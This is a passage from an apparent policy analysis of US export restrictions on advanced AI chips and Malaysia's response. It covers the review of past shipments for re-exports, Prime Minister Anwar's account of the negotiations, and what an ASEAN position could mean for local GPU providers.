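The government also responded to the accusation behind the rule. Customs and enforcement agencies will help examine past shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Malaysia has since asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so it can enforce the curbs. Such cooperation could eventually help honest providers if it persuades Washington that the risk of diversion has fallen. Until then, providers can expect both governments to question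 them about the same servers.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account of the negotiations only partly matches the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. He rejected similar limits on Chinese and other foreign companies that make chips there for their own markets. The five-country licence concerns advanced chips entering Malaysia or changing hands there. A local provider that wants 1,000 H100s would still need a licence under the arrangement Anwar described.

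By 6 December, Anwar had sent Johari and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, and was warning that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and favoured a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes four of the five countries on the new list. He said Malaysia was still negotiating. A joint approach would give these countries more influence in Washington, but the jobs Anwar mentioned are mainly in making chips, and an agreement that protected those factories might not help companies that rent out GPUs.
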